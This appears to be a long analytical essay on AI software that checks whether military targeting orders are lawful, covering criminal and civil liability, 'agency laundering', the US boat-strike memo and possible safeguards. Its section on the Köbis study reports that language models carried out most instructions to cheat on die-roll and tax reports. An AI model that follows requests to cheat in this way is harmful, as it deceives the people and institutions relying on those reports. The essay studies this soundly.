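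Scharf and Bazzy's proposal on accomplices draws on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. The court found that he had knowingly made a significant contribution to the attack on the village of Bogoro, including by supplying weapons, although he had not carried it out himself. Scharf and Bazzy argue that a person who knowingly deploys an AI system with foreseeable risks could similarly be an accessory to the acts of a "digital co-perpetrator".

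But Katanga knew that the people he was helping intended to commit crimes. Faulty software has no intentions, and knowing that a product sometimes makes mistakes is different from knowing that someone plans a massacre. Scharf and Bazzy also argue that knowingly taking a substantial risk can satisfy the ICC statute's general rule on intent, but an ICC pre-trial chamber rejected that reading in the *Bemba* case in 2009. Courts could change course, but adopting the proposal would be a larger step than the Katanga judgment was.

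### Prosecuting or suing the developer

Prosecutors would find it hard to convict the developer of a legality check under current law. Under the Rome Statute, a person is generally guilty of aiding a crime only if they act for the purpose of making it easier to commit, and these developers are normally trying to prevent crimes. Poor testing would not be enough, but an engineer could be guilty if a commander asked her to switch off flags for hospitals and she agreed in order to help him bomb one.

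Jenks discusses extending criminal liability to people who test AI-enabled weapons, which another scholar, Geoff Corn, has called procurement or acquisition accountability. Testers would be liable if they knew or should have known that a weapon might, for example, mistake a school for a command post, and could have reduced the risk but did not. For software that checks whether orders are legal, this would cover a tester who discovered that it ignored photographs and approved it without a warning. This would be a considerable change because the "should have known" standard in the Rome Statute applies to military commanders, not engineers. Jenks accepts that nobody would be criminally liable for an initial failure that was not reasonably foreseeable, just as nobody may be liable for an honest human error in war.

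Victims could try to sue the company instead, but American law gives military suppliers a *government contractor defence*. The Supreme Court set it out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter escape hatch. A supplier is not liable for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company whose software missed violations because the army had asked for fewer false alarms could probably use this defence, unless it had hidden a known weakness.

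Foreign victims of a wartime strike face a further barrier. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some of those killed sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that American law does not allow such suits over the armed forces' combat activities in wartime. The families of those killed in the warehouse would probably face the same barrier, even if the developer had concealed what its software could not read. The army would be better placed to sue, because it could claim that the company had broken its contract or lied about the product.

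## How an approval can launder an unlawful act

A dated record that the AI did not flag an order can help an officer at trial, so a commander who has already decided to break the law has a reason to obtain one. *Agency laundering* means hiding one's responsibility for an act by attributing it to a technology or process. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) compares it with money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with an honest business's takings so that all of it looks legitimate. Someone who launders agency mixes a personal decision with a process that looks proper.

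### The committee that was bound to agree

Their first example is the chair of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She has the authority to do it alone but would rather avoid her colleagues' anger, so she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows want the same thing. When people complain, she says that the committee decided. Rubel and colleagues build a definition from this example. A person launders his or her agency if all five of these conditions hold:

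1. The person is morally responsible for some matter.
2. He or she makes sure that another person or a process helps to cause what happens.
3. He or she credits that process, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far he or she caused the result.
5. He or she therefore fails to give an adequate account of it.

The fifth condition matters most. Rubel and colleagues hold that being responsible for something means that others may ask for one's reasons. The chair's colleagues cannot learn her reasons, because she sends their questions to the committee. In a second version, the chair expects the same result but appoints the committee because she believes the department should be governed democratically. The two committees could produce identical minutes, but this chair launders nothing, because the only act she has to explain is forming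 the committee, and she can explain it truthfully.

The hidden act need not be wrong in itself. The chair, for example, was entitled to abolish the subject. Similarly, a commander launders her agency if she answers every question about a lawful strike by pointing to the software, because people may still fairly ask why she chose to carry it out.

The second condition is harder for a legality check to meet, because the check is only advisory. If headquarters forbids a strike until the software returns no flag, that result helps bring about the strike. If the commander would have gone ahead anyway and nobody else relied on the result, the software caused nothing, and citing it later is only a bad excuse. But the lack of a flag may also have kept other people, such as a deputy, from objecting.

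### Telling cover from carelessness

Suppose again that the check raises no flag and the colonel's strike on the warehouse kills 14 civilians. In an honest miss, the colonel read everything in her file and asked whether anyone was sheltering nearby, but an analyst had misfiled the photograph of the families. The order may still have been unlawful because her staff neglected a precaution, but she can explain what she did. In careless reliance, the photograph was in her file, but she never opened it. In the third case, she had seen the photograph, knew that families were inside, and ran the check so that she would have a result to show an inquiry.

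Only the third is laundering in the strict sense, where someone uses an approval to hide a decision they know is hard to defend. Rubel and colleagues think their definition also appears to allow inadvertent laundering, though they leave its moral importance open. In one of their main cases, from 2017, Facebook's automated advertising system let ProPublica reporters aim an advertisement at users in a category called "Jew hater". The company said it had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues call this laundering even if Facebook was merely negligent, because pointing to the algorithm did not explain why the company had built the system with so little supervision.

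By that looser standard, the careless colonel would launder her agency after the strike if she told the inquiry only that the software had found no problem. If she instead admitted that she had not opened the photograph before the strike, she would still have been negligent but would have hidden nothing.

An inquiry could look for several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Honest miss | Careless reliance | Approval as cover |
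|---|---|---|---|
| What the officer knew | Had not seen the decisive fact and could not easily have found it | Had it to hand and did not look | Had seen it or heard about it |
| When the officer decided | After reviewing the file | On seeing no flag | Before running the check |
| What the software received | What the officer knew | Whatever the staff supplied | Less than the officer knew |
| Earlier results for the same order | Kept in the file | Kept, perhaps unread | Missing from the file |
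| The officer's account afterwards | Gives his or her own reasons | Has few reasons to give | Points to the result and resists further questions |

No single row is conclusive. Busy officers leave out facts by accident, a plan that changes four times will produce four results, and an officer who makes up her mind early may still sincerely want a last check. The strongest evidence is a gap between what the officer knew and what the software received. Proof of that gap will often come from outside the software's records, such as a message in which the colonel discussed the families the night before.

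Missing results matter because a favourable opinion is worth less if somebody picked it from several. Suppose a lawyer wrongly approves one unlawful order in ten. If an official asks five such lawyers, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves an unlawful order is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. An inquiry that saw only the approval would assume the chance had been 10%. (These numbers are invented, and real lawyers' mistakes tend to coincide, which would bring the figure down.)

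### Asking a machine to cheat

Few people like to think of themselves as dishonest, which limits how much they cheat. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether handing a task to a machine weakens that limit. In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true total was 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

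One group reported the rolls themselves. The others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them. In a second study, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their results closely matched those of the first study.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
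| The participant | Typed in each roll | About 95% |
| Program with explicit rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports, one honest and two dishonest | About 50% |
| Program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the *moral cost* of cheating, meaning the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. A participant who writes a rule to report every die roll of one as a six has to spell out the lie. A vaguer instruction, such as turning a dial towards profit, makes cheating easier to ask for because the participant can leave the lie unstated and claim not to have known exactly what the program would do.

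That explanation fits the order of the results, but the experiments do not establish it directly. Honesty also fell from 95% to 75% when participants had to state explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop, and vagueness cannot explain it. They asked participants afterwards about guilt and similar feelings and found no clear pattern.

The 15% figure also calls for caution. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest, so someone who set it at random would count as honest about one time in seven. The main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, but careless use of the dial would raise those numbers too.

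In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a language model. By their own description, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they did not request significantly more cheating from the machine than from the human (p = 0.12). A fourth study used a tax game, in which people declared earnings and a 35% tax went to the Red Cross. People intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

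The agents who received the instructions differed much more. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they would have earned more by complying. The models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. In the tax game, however, 35% of both human and machine agents stayed completely honest despite such instructions. Most of the other humans cheated less than instructed, while nearly all the other models cheated fully.

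All four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old. Their compliance rates are no guide to current systems, which developers have trained differently. The findings about the people giving the instructions are less likely to become outdated, since the first two studies used no language model.

These tasks also differ from a legality check because the participants handed over an act, reporting a number, while an officer who runs a legality check hands over part of the review and still issues the order. The officer has already written down what he or she wants done, which is closer to stating explicit rules than to turning a dial. The experiments therefore don't show that a legality check would make officers more willing to break the law.

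They apply more directly to a headquarters that sets a goal and leaves the method to others. A general who demands twice as many strikes a day, and says the software will deal with legality, never has to order an unlawful attack. Staff who fall behind may still produce unlawful attacks, and the general can say he relied on the software's check. He would resemble the participant who turns the dial towards profit, except that he depends on people to carry out his demand, and some of them may refuse.

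In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants who could pick an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. An army comparing two legality checks could similarly prefer the one that seldom flags anything. It might have an honest reason, such as fewer false alarms, or it might want approvals, and no one could tell which from the purchase alone.

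### The boat-strike memo

Institutions can seek approval as cover without any software. Critics describe the Trump administration's legal memo on its attacks on suspected smuggling boats as this kind of cover. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote the memo, and it also wrote the interrogation memos of 2002.

*Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a case about whether the memo must become public, sets out the order of events. President Trump authorised force against designated criminal groups on 25 July 2025, and Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered strikes on 5 August. The first strikes came on 2 September and the office issued its memo on 5 September, so the finished document cannot have informed the first attack. Officials may have had a draft or spoken advice by then, since the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution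 over smuggling boat strikes*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the administration sought the opinion in July.

Most of what is publicly known about the memo's reasoning comes from unnamed officials. The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs* (2025) reports that the lawyers treat the drugs as the military target because selling them pays for the cartels' supposed war against the United States. Under this reasoning, the people on board are collateral damage, and their deaths are acceptable if they are proportionate to the advantage of destroying the cargo. Trump gave a different explanation in public, saying that the drugs on each destroyed boat would have killed 25,000 Americans.

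A later memo from the same office, on the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, may reveal more of the office's reasoning. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* quotes a passage that treats "assisting in war-sustaining activities" as direct participation in hostilities, and criticises it as wrong in law. Under the quoted passage, the crews are themselves lawful targets, whereas under the first memo's reported reasoning they are bystanders. The two views don't prove bad faith, since lawyers often argue in the alternative, but the United States could give a dead crewman's relative at least three different reasons for killing him.

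The memo resembles a legality check more closely in where its facts came from. *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump’s Claims* (Goddard, 2025) quotes a New York Times report that the memo depends on the existence of an armed conflict with the cartels, a premise drawn heavily from the White House's own assertions. If that is right, the people who wanted the approval supplied the claim it rests on, as a commander's staff supply the facts that a legality check compares with the law.

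The Justice Department denies that the approval is a pretext. Its spokesperson told The Intercept that the strikes complied with the law of war, that the orders were therefore lawful, and that personnel, who must follow lawful orders, cannot be prosecuted for doing so. The conclusion follows from the premise that the strikes complied with the law of war, but that premise is in dispute. Rebecca Ingber, a former State Department lawyer who considers the strikes manifestly unlawful, said the memo does not itself confer immunity, though good-faith reliance on it would be "a significant hurdle to prosecution".

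Whether someone used the memo to launder responsibility depends on what that person knew and intended. A drone operator who has heard only that government lawyers approved the campaign may be relying on them honestly, or carelessly if he has seen things that should worry him. The officials who requested the memo are in a different position, because military and civilian lawyers had reportedly objected before the strikes began. Brian Finucane, another former State Department lawyer, calls the memo "legal backfilling" for a decision already made. But an official who sincerely wanted to settle a disagreement among lawyers would also have asked a more senior legal office. The request, the drafts and any instructions about the answer could help show which explanation is right, but none of them is public.

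Approval from senior officials also protects people unevenly. The Intercept notes that military courts convicted low-ranking guards for abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, while senior officials faced no legal consequences for the torture of detainees. A Senate committee concluded in 2008 that interrogation policies approved by senior officials, including Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, had conveyed that physical pressure and degradation were appropriate. Those approvals helped create the climate in which the guards acted.

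### Casualty thresholds and the Lavender dispute

Officers can also treat a number as an approval. Senior officers chose the American casualty cut-off described earlier to determine when commanders should ask a higher headquarters. But an officer whose estimate falls below such a figure can easily say that the strike was "within limits", as if the figure were a legal limit.

Rubel and colleagues describe the same move at the ride-hailing company Uber. Its app encouraged drivers to work at certain times by predicting *surge pricing*, or higher fares when demand exceeds supply. Drivers who responded added to the supply, which made the higher fares less likely. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, had said that the market set the price, not the company. Rubel and colleagues call this laundering because Uber had designed the system that defined a surge, and it used the predictions to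 attract drivers. They see no laundering in the app's reminders about drivers' own earnings goals, since Uber openly described those as a way to keep people driving. Likewise, a headquarters that publishes and defends its casualty threshold is accountable for it in a way that one citing "the system" is not.

The best-known dispute about software and thresholds concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that staff early in the war often did little more than confirm that a target was male before approving a strike. They also said the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify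 militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Later reporting focused more on commanders' decisions. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said it followed the law.

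The public evidence does not settle how much checking each target received. Responsibility for the thresholds is clearer, because software does not decide how many civilian deaths an army will accept. If the unnamed officers are right, staff treated the system's mark and a permitted number of civilian deaths as enough to approve a strike, and may never have asked whether the deaths expected from that particular strike were excessive. The IDF says analysts and commanders made the decisions themselves, in which case they cannot use the software as an excuse.

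Critics who blame "the AI" for the deaths may therefore help the people who set the limits escape responsibility. Rubel and colleagues similarly argue that claiming a responsibility gap exists can itself be a way of laundering agency. In their example, a robotic toy injures a child, and the manufacturer says nobody could have predicted what the toy would learn to do. That claim draws attention away from the manufacturer's decision to sell the toy without fully testing it.

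### How a record can expose as well as cover

A commander who uses a legality check for cover has to create evidence to get it. The check can store what the officer submitted, when, and what came back, whereas a conversation with a sympathetic lawyer may leave no trace. Köbis and colleagues expect delegation to machines to increase unethical behaviour, but suggest that the extra evidence it leaves may partly offset the increase. If the colonel's file shows that she opened the photograph of the families an hour before she ran the check, and the check's log shows that she left them out, the result she wanted for her defence can be used as evidence that she withheld what she knew.

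Relying on an approval in public can open it to scrutiny. In the boat-strike case, officials cited the memo to show that the strikes were lawful, which weakened their grounds for withholding it. The government argued that the memo was confidential legal advice and part of its internal deliberations. Engelmayer rejected both claims in September 2026 because the Defense Department had adopted the memo as its "working law", the rules it actually applied, and an agency may not keep a body of secret law. He wrote that the government could not be surprised by this after its "repeated public statements embracing the OLC memo", according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'*.

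The judge also ordered the government to give him the name of everyone who had seen the memo, with the dates and the reasons. A legality check could record most of that automatically. The Pentagon's general counsel had sworn only that access was limited to a few senior officials, military leaders and their lawyers, which the judge found too vague. The government asked him to withdraw the order, arguing that it violated the separation of powers, but he refused on 27 October. When CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* mentioned the case late in 2026, more than a year after the first strikes, he had still not decided whether a separate privilege for advice to the president protects the memo, and the public could not read it.

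An officer has little to fear from evidence that the government can withhold for so long. Classified logs from a legality check would raise the same problem, particularly if the command under investigation controlled them.

People outside the command must also be able to question the result. Rubel and colleagues describe how the Houston school district used a company's secret formula to rate its teachers, and in three years removed between 20% and 25% of those rated ineffective. The district had plenty of records, but teachers could not use them to find out how the formula had produced their scores. The district would not correct a mistake in one score, because that meant paying to recalculate everyone's and might change other teachers' results. A court agreed with the teachers that this violated their right to due process.

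Rubel and colleagues say that the Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis for crimes connected with a drive-by shooting avoided laundering. The judge cited a software score that rated Loomis a high risk, but also gave his own reasons, based on Loomis's conduct. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence and said that judges must support any use of such scores with independent reasons. If the judge had written only that he agreed with the score, Rubel and colleagues would have called it laundering, however carefully he had considered the case in private.

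They concede that the judge may have found his reasons after seeing the score. A commander could do the same with a legality check, and a written explanation made to fit the absence of a flag would look much like a sincere one. An inquiry could still test that explanation against the target file, whereas a bare result would give it nothing to test.

The prospect of an inquiry may also change who uses the check. A commander who plans to break the law and expects investigators to read the log may skip the check. An honest officer who asks about a doubtful order leaves a record of those doubts, which a prosecutor could later present as evidence that the officer knew the order was unlawful. If investigators routinely interpret such records that way, careful officers will ask less often.

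## Rules and designs that keep the commander answerable

Armies could try to protect officers' judgment by changing anything from a line on the screen to military regulations. The evidence for these remedies again comes from other kinds of work. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. A remedy aimed at one may do little about the others. Training officers, for example, will not correct a misleading display or a headquarters that rewards only speed.

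### Judging the order before the software does

An officer could record a judgment of the order before seeing the software's result. This forces the officer to form a view and gives an inquiry a record to compare with the target file. It helps whether officers check orders less carefully because they trust the software or because they expect others to share the blame.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) used mock criminal cases to test whether it matters if people see an AI's estimate before or after making their own judgment. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed the same way. About half saw a supposed AI's estimate of the defendant's guilt before judging, and the rest judged first. In the last case, the AI's estimate contradicted the witnesses. Across this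 experiment and a second one, wrong estimates reduced accuracy more when participants saw them before judging.

Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing wrong AI advice did better than those who saw it first, though both groups showed automation bias. The West Point cadets, who seldom switched to the AI's wrong answer, had also made their own judgment first.

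These participants all received a stated answer rather than silence. A false "low probability of guilt" is fairly similar to a false all-clear, but the people judging were volunteers, and no lives depended on their judgments.

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's flag takes officers a few minutes per order, and busy officers may type "lawful" every time. A form on which they must state what the target is, how the staff verified it and who might be nearby would be harder to fill in without thinking. Officers may also defend their first view against a correct flag. In another experiment that Agudo and colleagues review, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a computer's prediction. Only a minority changed their answer. Headquarters would have to make clear that officers can change their minds without penalty.

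### What the screen shows

A legality check could report concerns but never certify an order as lawful, so that officers don't take the absence of a flag as legal advice. When it flags nothing, the screen could state what the software compared and what it lacked, for example "Compared the order's text with the protected-site list. Did not read images." The colonel who approved the warehouse strike would then have had a reason to open the photograph.

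The evidence that better wording helps is weak. The makers of the mammogram software intended it only to prompt a closer look, but the people reading the images seem to have treated unmarked ones as healthy. More explanation may not help either. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people received advice on which way to manoeuvre. Those using a version designed to be more transparent followed wrong advice in 60.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% for those using the ordinary version. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that transparency helped.

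A legality check that shows the facts behind its result might keep officers reading longer than one that shows only a coloured light. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants whose dashboard heavily condensed the applicants' data spent less time on the screen that showed it. Participants who checked more of the information also chose better applicants.

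Officers will stop reading a list of limits if it is the same every time, so the software should mention images only when the target file contains some.

### Written reasons after either result

If officers must give reasons only when they override a flag, they have less to do when the software doesn't flag an order, and so have a reason to hope it won't. An army could remove that incentive by requiring officers to give a sentence or two of reasons for going ahead, whether or not the software flags the order. This mainly addresses laundering, since a commander could no longer answer an inquiry by pointing only to the software's result.

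An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, proposes that every strike based on an AI recommendation produce a record of the model, its confidence score, the evidence used to verify the target, and any doubts about the training data. Higher headquarters would collect the records. Similar records for an AI legality check could show that one version of the software kept missing a certain kind of site. But they would not show what the commander thought, so the army would also need to record the commander's reasons.

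No experiment described so far tests whether writing reasons makes people more careful, and the practice may only produce stock phrases. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, warns that a decision with legal or ethical consequences can turn into a "box ticking ritual". A lawyer could discourage this by reading a random sample of the written reasons. With a 5% sample, an officer who signs 40 orders a night could expect questions about two of them. That would give officers the individual feedback that kept people checking in Cymek's experiments on shared monitoring.

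### Planted orders and practice failures

Airports test their baggage screeners with false threats. The X-ray system inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the picture of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. An army could likewise insert fake unlawful orders among the real orders that officers review, choosing fakes that the legality check does not flag.

Planting unlawful orders among the unflagged ones would make violations less rare. In the earlier invented example, about one unflagged order in 9,800 was unlawful. Planting one among every 200 would raise that rate about 50 times. Jeremy Wolfe's group, which had shown how often people miss rare targets, reported in 2007 that short sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets after they became rare again. The study used a laboratory search task, so it supports the principle but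 doesn't show how much officers would benefit.

Planted orders would also let an army measure what share of unlawful orders its officers miss while they have the software, which it can hardly learn any other way. If officers caught 30 of 50 planted orders, the army could estimate their catch rate at 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points.

Somebody might carry out a planted order, so the method is unsuitable for a crew in combat. It suits a planning staff, where a controller can withdraw the order long before it reaches a weapon. Officers may also resent superiors who try to trick them. Worse, if someone objected to a commander's unlawful order, the commander could claim it was only a test. To prevent this, an independent office would have to register each planted order in advance.

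Training can provide similar experience away from operations. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments with simulated process control in which people relied less on an automated aid after seeing it fail during training. In their own experiment, telling participants that the system could make errors led them to verify more. But Skitka's students still relied on their aid when it gave no alert, despite such a warning, so officers probably need to experience for themselves an aid missing violations.

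Exercises with the software switched off would also keep officers able to work without it. French and Lindsay (2022) describe a precedent in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars and later restored it, because the fleet wanted a backup for GPS and officers who could tell when GPS was wrong. Officers could need practice in legal judgment for the same two reasons. The exercises would take training time, which staffs rarely have to spare.

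### Telling officers they will answer for accuracy

Commanders could tell officers in advance that they will answer for the accuracy of their decisions. This targets moral hazard in the strict sense, because officers would expect to bear more of any loss. The best-known evidence is a flight-simulator experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. According to Kupfer and colleagues, it found that people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

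*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit in simulated combat, where 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

Other attempts failed, including the one by Mosier and colleagues with professional pilots. Kupfer and colleagues found that telling people they were responsible for a hiring decision did not make them verify more. Perhaps a sentence in the instructions does not make people expect hard questions afterwards. An army would probably achieve little by adding "the user remains responsible" to the login screen.

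What officers answer for also matters. If a colonel's evaluation depends on how many strikes her unit completes, she has a reason to quickly accept the absence of a warning from the AI, even after being told that accuracy matters. But officers who fear blame for every unlawful strike they miss may cancel lawful ones, including some that would protect their own soldiers.

### The lawyer's part

The most familiar safeguard is to keep a human legal adviser in the process. The adviser helps only if they examine the order independently, because an adviser who reads the software's result first may be anchored by it, just as the commander is.

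Under The Cove's draft procedures, a legal officer asks five questions aloud and the commander acknowledges each. The questions include whether the target is lawful on evidence that does not come from the AI, where the recommendation's data came from, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. That last question may bring out a doubt nobody has yet voiced. For larger risks, such as a high estimate of civilian harm, another draft procedure requires a second person to authorise the strike.

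Lawyers are also starting to use language models. In *Large Language Models*, DeLaCerda advises American military lawyers on the risks, though he discusses general legal work rather than targeting. These lawyers may enter controlled government information only into approved systems, and they must also protect their clients' confidences. A model approved for government information might still expose a defence lawyer's questions to prosecutors in the same service. Removing the sensitive facts makes the answer less useful. DeLaCerda notes that the US Navy has recommended against any operational use of commercial models, but he expects that lawyers may eventually have to consider whether avoiding such tools makes them less competent.

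For legality checks, the larger risk is that the lawyer consults the same model as the commander. The second opinion would then have the same blind spots as the first. A lawyer can use a model to find a treaty rule and then verify the rule in the treaty, but asking the model whether the strike is lawful is just another automated legality check.

Lawyers are also the most expensive remedy, and there may be fewer of them in future. Shoker and Dorsey report in *Testing the Limits* that Hegseth has ordered a second "ruthless review" of the American military's legal corps. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

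### A rule that silence is no defence

Army regulations could state that the lack of a flag does not count as verifying a target and does not excuse an officer for failing to check it. An officer who hoped to share blame with the software would then know the army would not accept that excuse.

Sari and Evans (2026) give the legal basis for this in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, where they write that people who give a task to a machine do not give it their duty to respect the law. They discuss a teaching card, which Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped to produce, in which a commander launches an urgent strike on the recommendation of an AI system with flawed data about civilian movements. The card suggests that the commander might have reconsidered if the system had highlighted the limits of its data. Sari and Evans agree that the system should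 have been designed to do so, but they hold that this design flaw does not reduce the commander's obligations.

They also accept that commanders need not test every system personally and may rely, where appropriate, on the experts who did. A rule that treated the software's result as worthless would therefore go too far. A better rule would let officers cite the result as evidence of what they believed, but not as a substitute for a feasible precaution. It could govern military discipline and promotion, but it could not bind the International Criminal Court, which would still have to decide what the accused knew.

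On its own, the rule could turn hurried officers into "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. So it should also hold whoever sets a time limit responsible for the precautions that the limit leaves no time to take.

### Offering options, or deciding in advance

French and Lindsay want to change what the commander does by making military AI an *option generator*, which presents several courses of action with arguments for and against each. It must never present only one, because they think a single option becomes "the voice of authority". The AI could remind troops of the law and the rules of engagement, but people would interpret both.

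French and Lindsay base part of their case on a variation of Milgram's obedience experiments in which a dissenting peer or a second authority could make participants less likely to obey the person giving orders. They think a calm question from a machine might have the same effect. They also cite Haditha, Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005. An analysis of one minute of that episode found that the Marines had missed signs that a car was harmless, such as how high it rode on its wheels. French and Lindsay imagine software that reports only that the car seems to be civilian and is not carrying a heavy load.

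It is hard to remind soldiers of the rules without also interpreting them. Another of their sample messages states that civilians are probably present, that the rules forbid firing unless fired upon, and that nobody has fired, which leaves the soldier little to interpret. If a system both generates options and checks their legality, a commander who sees three unflagged strikes may assume that all three are lawful and consider only which is best. The options should therefore always include not attacking.

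French and Lindsay also say the crew of the Vincennes trusted a computer's wrong identification, whereas Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected a correct one. If Kahn and colleagues are right, offering the crew more information would not have been enough.

Devitt proposes that a commander write an *advance control directive* before using an autonomous system that will act too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow. The directive would set out what the system may and may not do. She models it on advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. Before writing it, the commander would work with the system in simulations, slowing down fast systems to consider each decision.

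Devitt designed this for autonomous systems, but it could be adapted to a legality check. A commander could decide, with a lawyer and without time pressure, which flags always stop an attack, which kinds of target need human review even without a flag, and who may override the software. She would then have thought carefully about the rules her staff apply at night.

Devitt acknowledges that medical directives, the basis of her model, have often failed to produce the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and patients cannot foresee every choice. War is at least as hard to foresee. She replies that designers can limit a machine to functions that a commander can plan for. That works better for protecting a fixed list of hospitals than for judging proportionality, which depends on who is in a building that day. Staff and commanders could also use a directive to avoid responsibility,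 with staff citing the commander's signature and the commander citing the staff's judgment. Devitt would not count the signature of a commander who received only part of the relevant information, since that commander has not truly agreed to what follows.

### What states have written

Official texts say much more about human judgment over weapons than about software that checks whether orders are lawful. The United States launched the non-binding 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and the states that joined it support training that helps people understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. This would cover a legality check in a general way, but it does not specify what an officer should do when the check raises no flag.

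The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons concern machines that select and attack targets. In September 2025, 42 states told the talks they favoured "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, which notes that Australia was not among them. An advisory check mostly falls outside that debate. It fits better in the separate exchanges on military AI that the UN held in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for that meeting, warned of automation bias and called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Whether the moratorium would cover a legality check depends on how officers use the check. If staff approve whatever it leaves unflagged, it can become the basis for their decisions.

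In Britain's policy on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, the section on ethics and law has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, as Sari and Evans point out. The policy's passages on assurance, the work of showing that a system performs as it should, do not mention law. A company building a legality check would learn little from such a policy about what the check would have to get right.

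Australia's March 2026 policy requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles, and proportionate controls. It commits the country to legal reviews of new weapons, means and methods of warfare under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The Cove criticises the policy for not yet defining the standard for a commander who receives an AI recommendation with seconds to decide. The Cove also asks whether decision-support software needs a new review when its maker updates or replaces the model.

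An advisory legality check might not require legal review under Article 36. Sari and Evans conclude that software whose output only feeds into a commander's decision is neither a means nor a method of attack. They would probably conclude otherwise if its output triggered attacks without a human decision. States that want these checks legally reviewed may therefore need a separate requirement.

American policy has the same gap. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not cover a program that comments on an order, because such a program is not a weapon. Commercial safety tests do not fill the gap either. Shoker, who used to work at OpenAI, and Dorsey write that the tests AI companies use to decide whether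 a language model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

The works cited here describe no rule about AI legality checks in any of these policies. An academic article by Sari and Evans comes closest to the subject by separating a machine's factual findings from its legal ones.

### Decisions made in seconds

Sceptics can argue that most of these measures are practical only in peacetime. The Cove describes a commander who receives an AI recommendation at 2.47 in the morning and has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, with 30 seconds for a lawyer to advise. Nobody will write reasons or consider several options in that time. Shoker and Dorsey report that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Sari and Evans add that reviewing every output by hand would slow targeting to human speed, which calls into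 question the value of the software.

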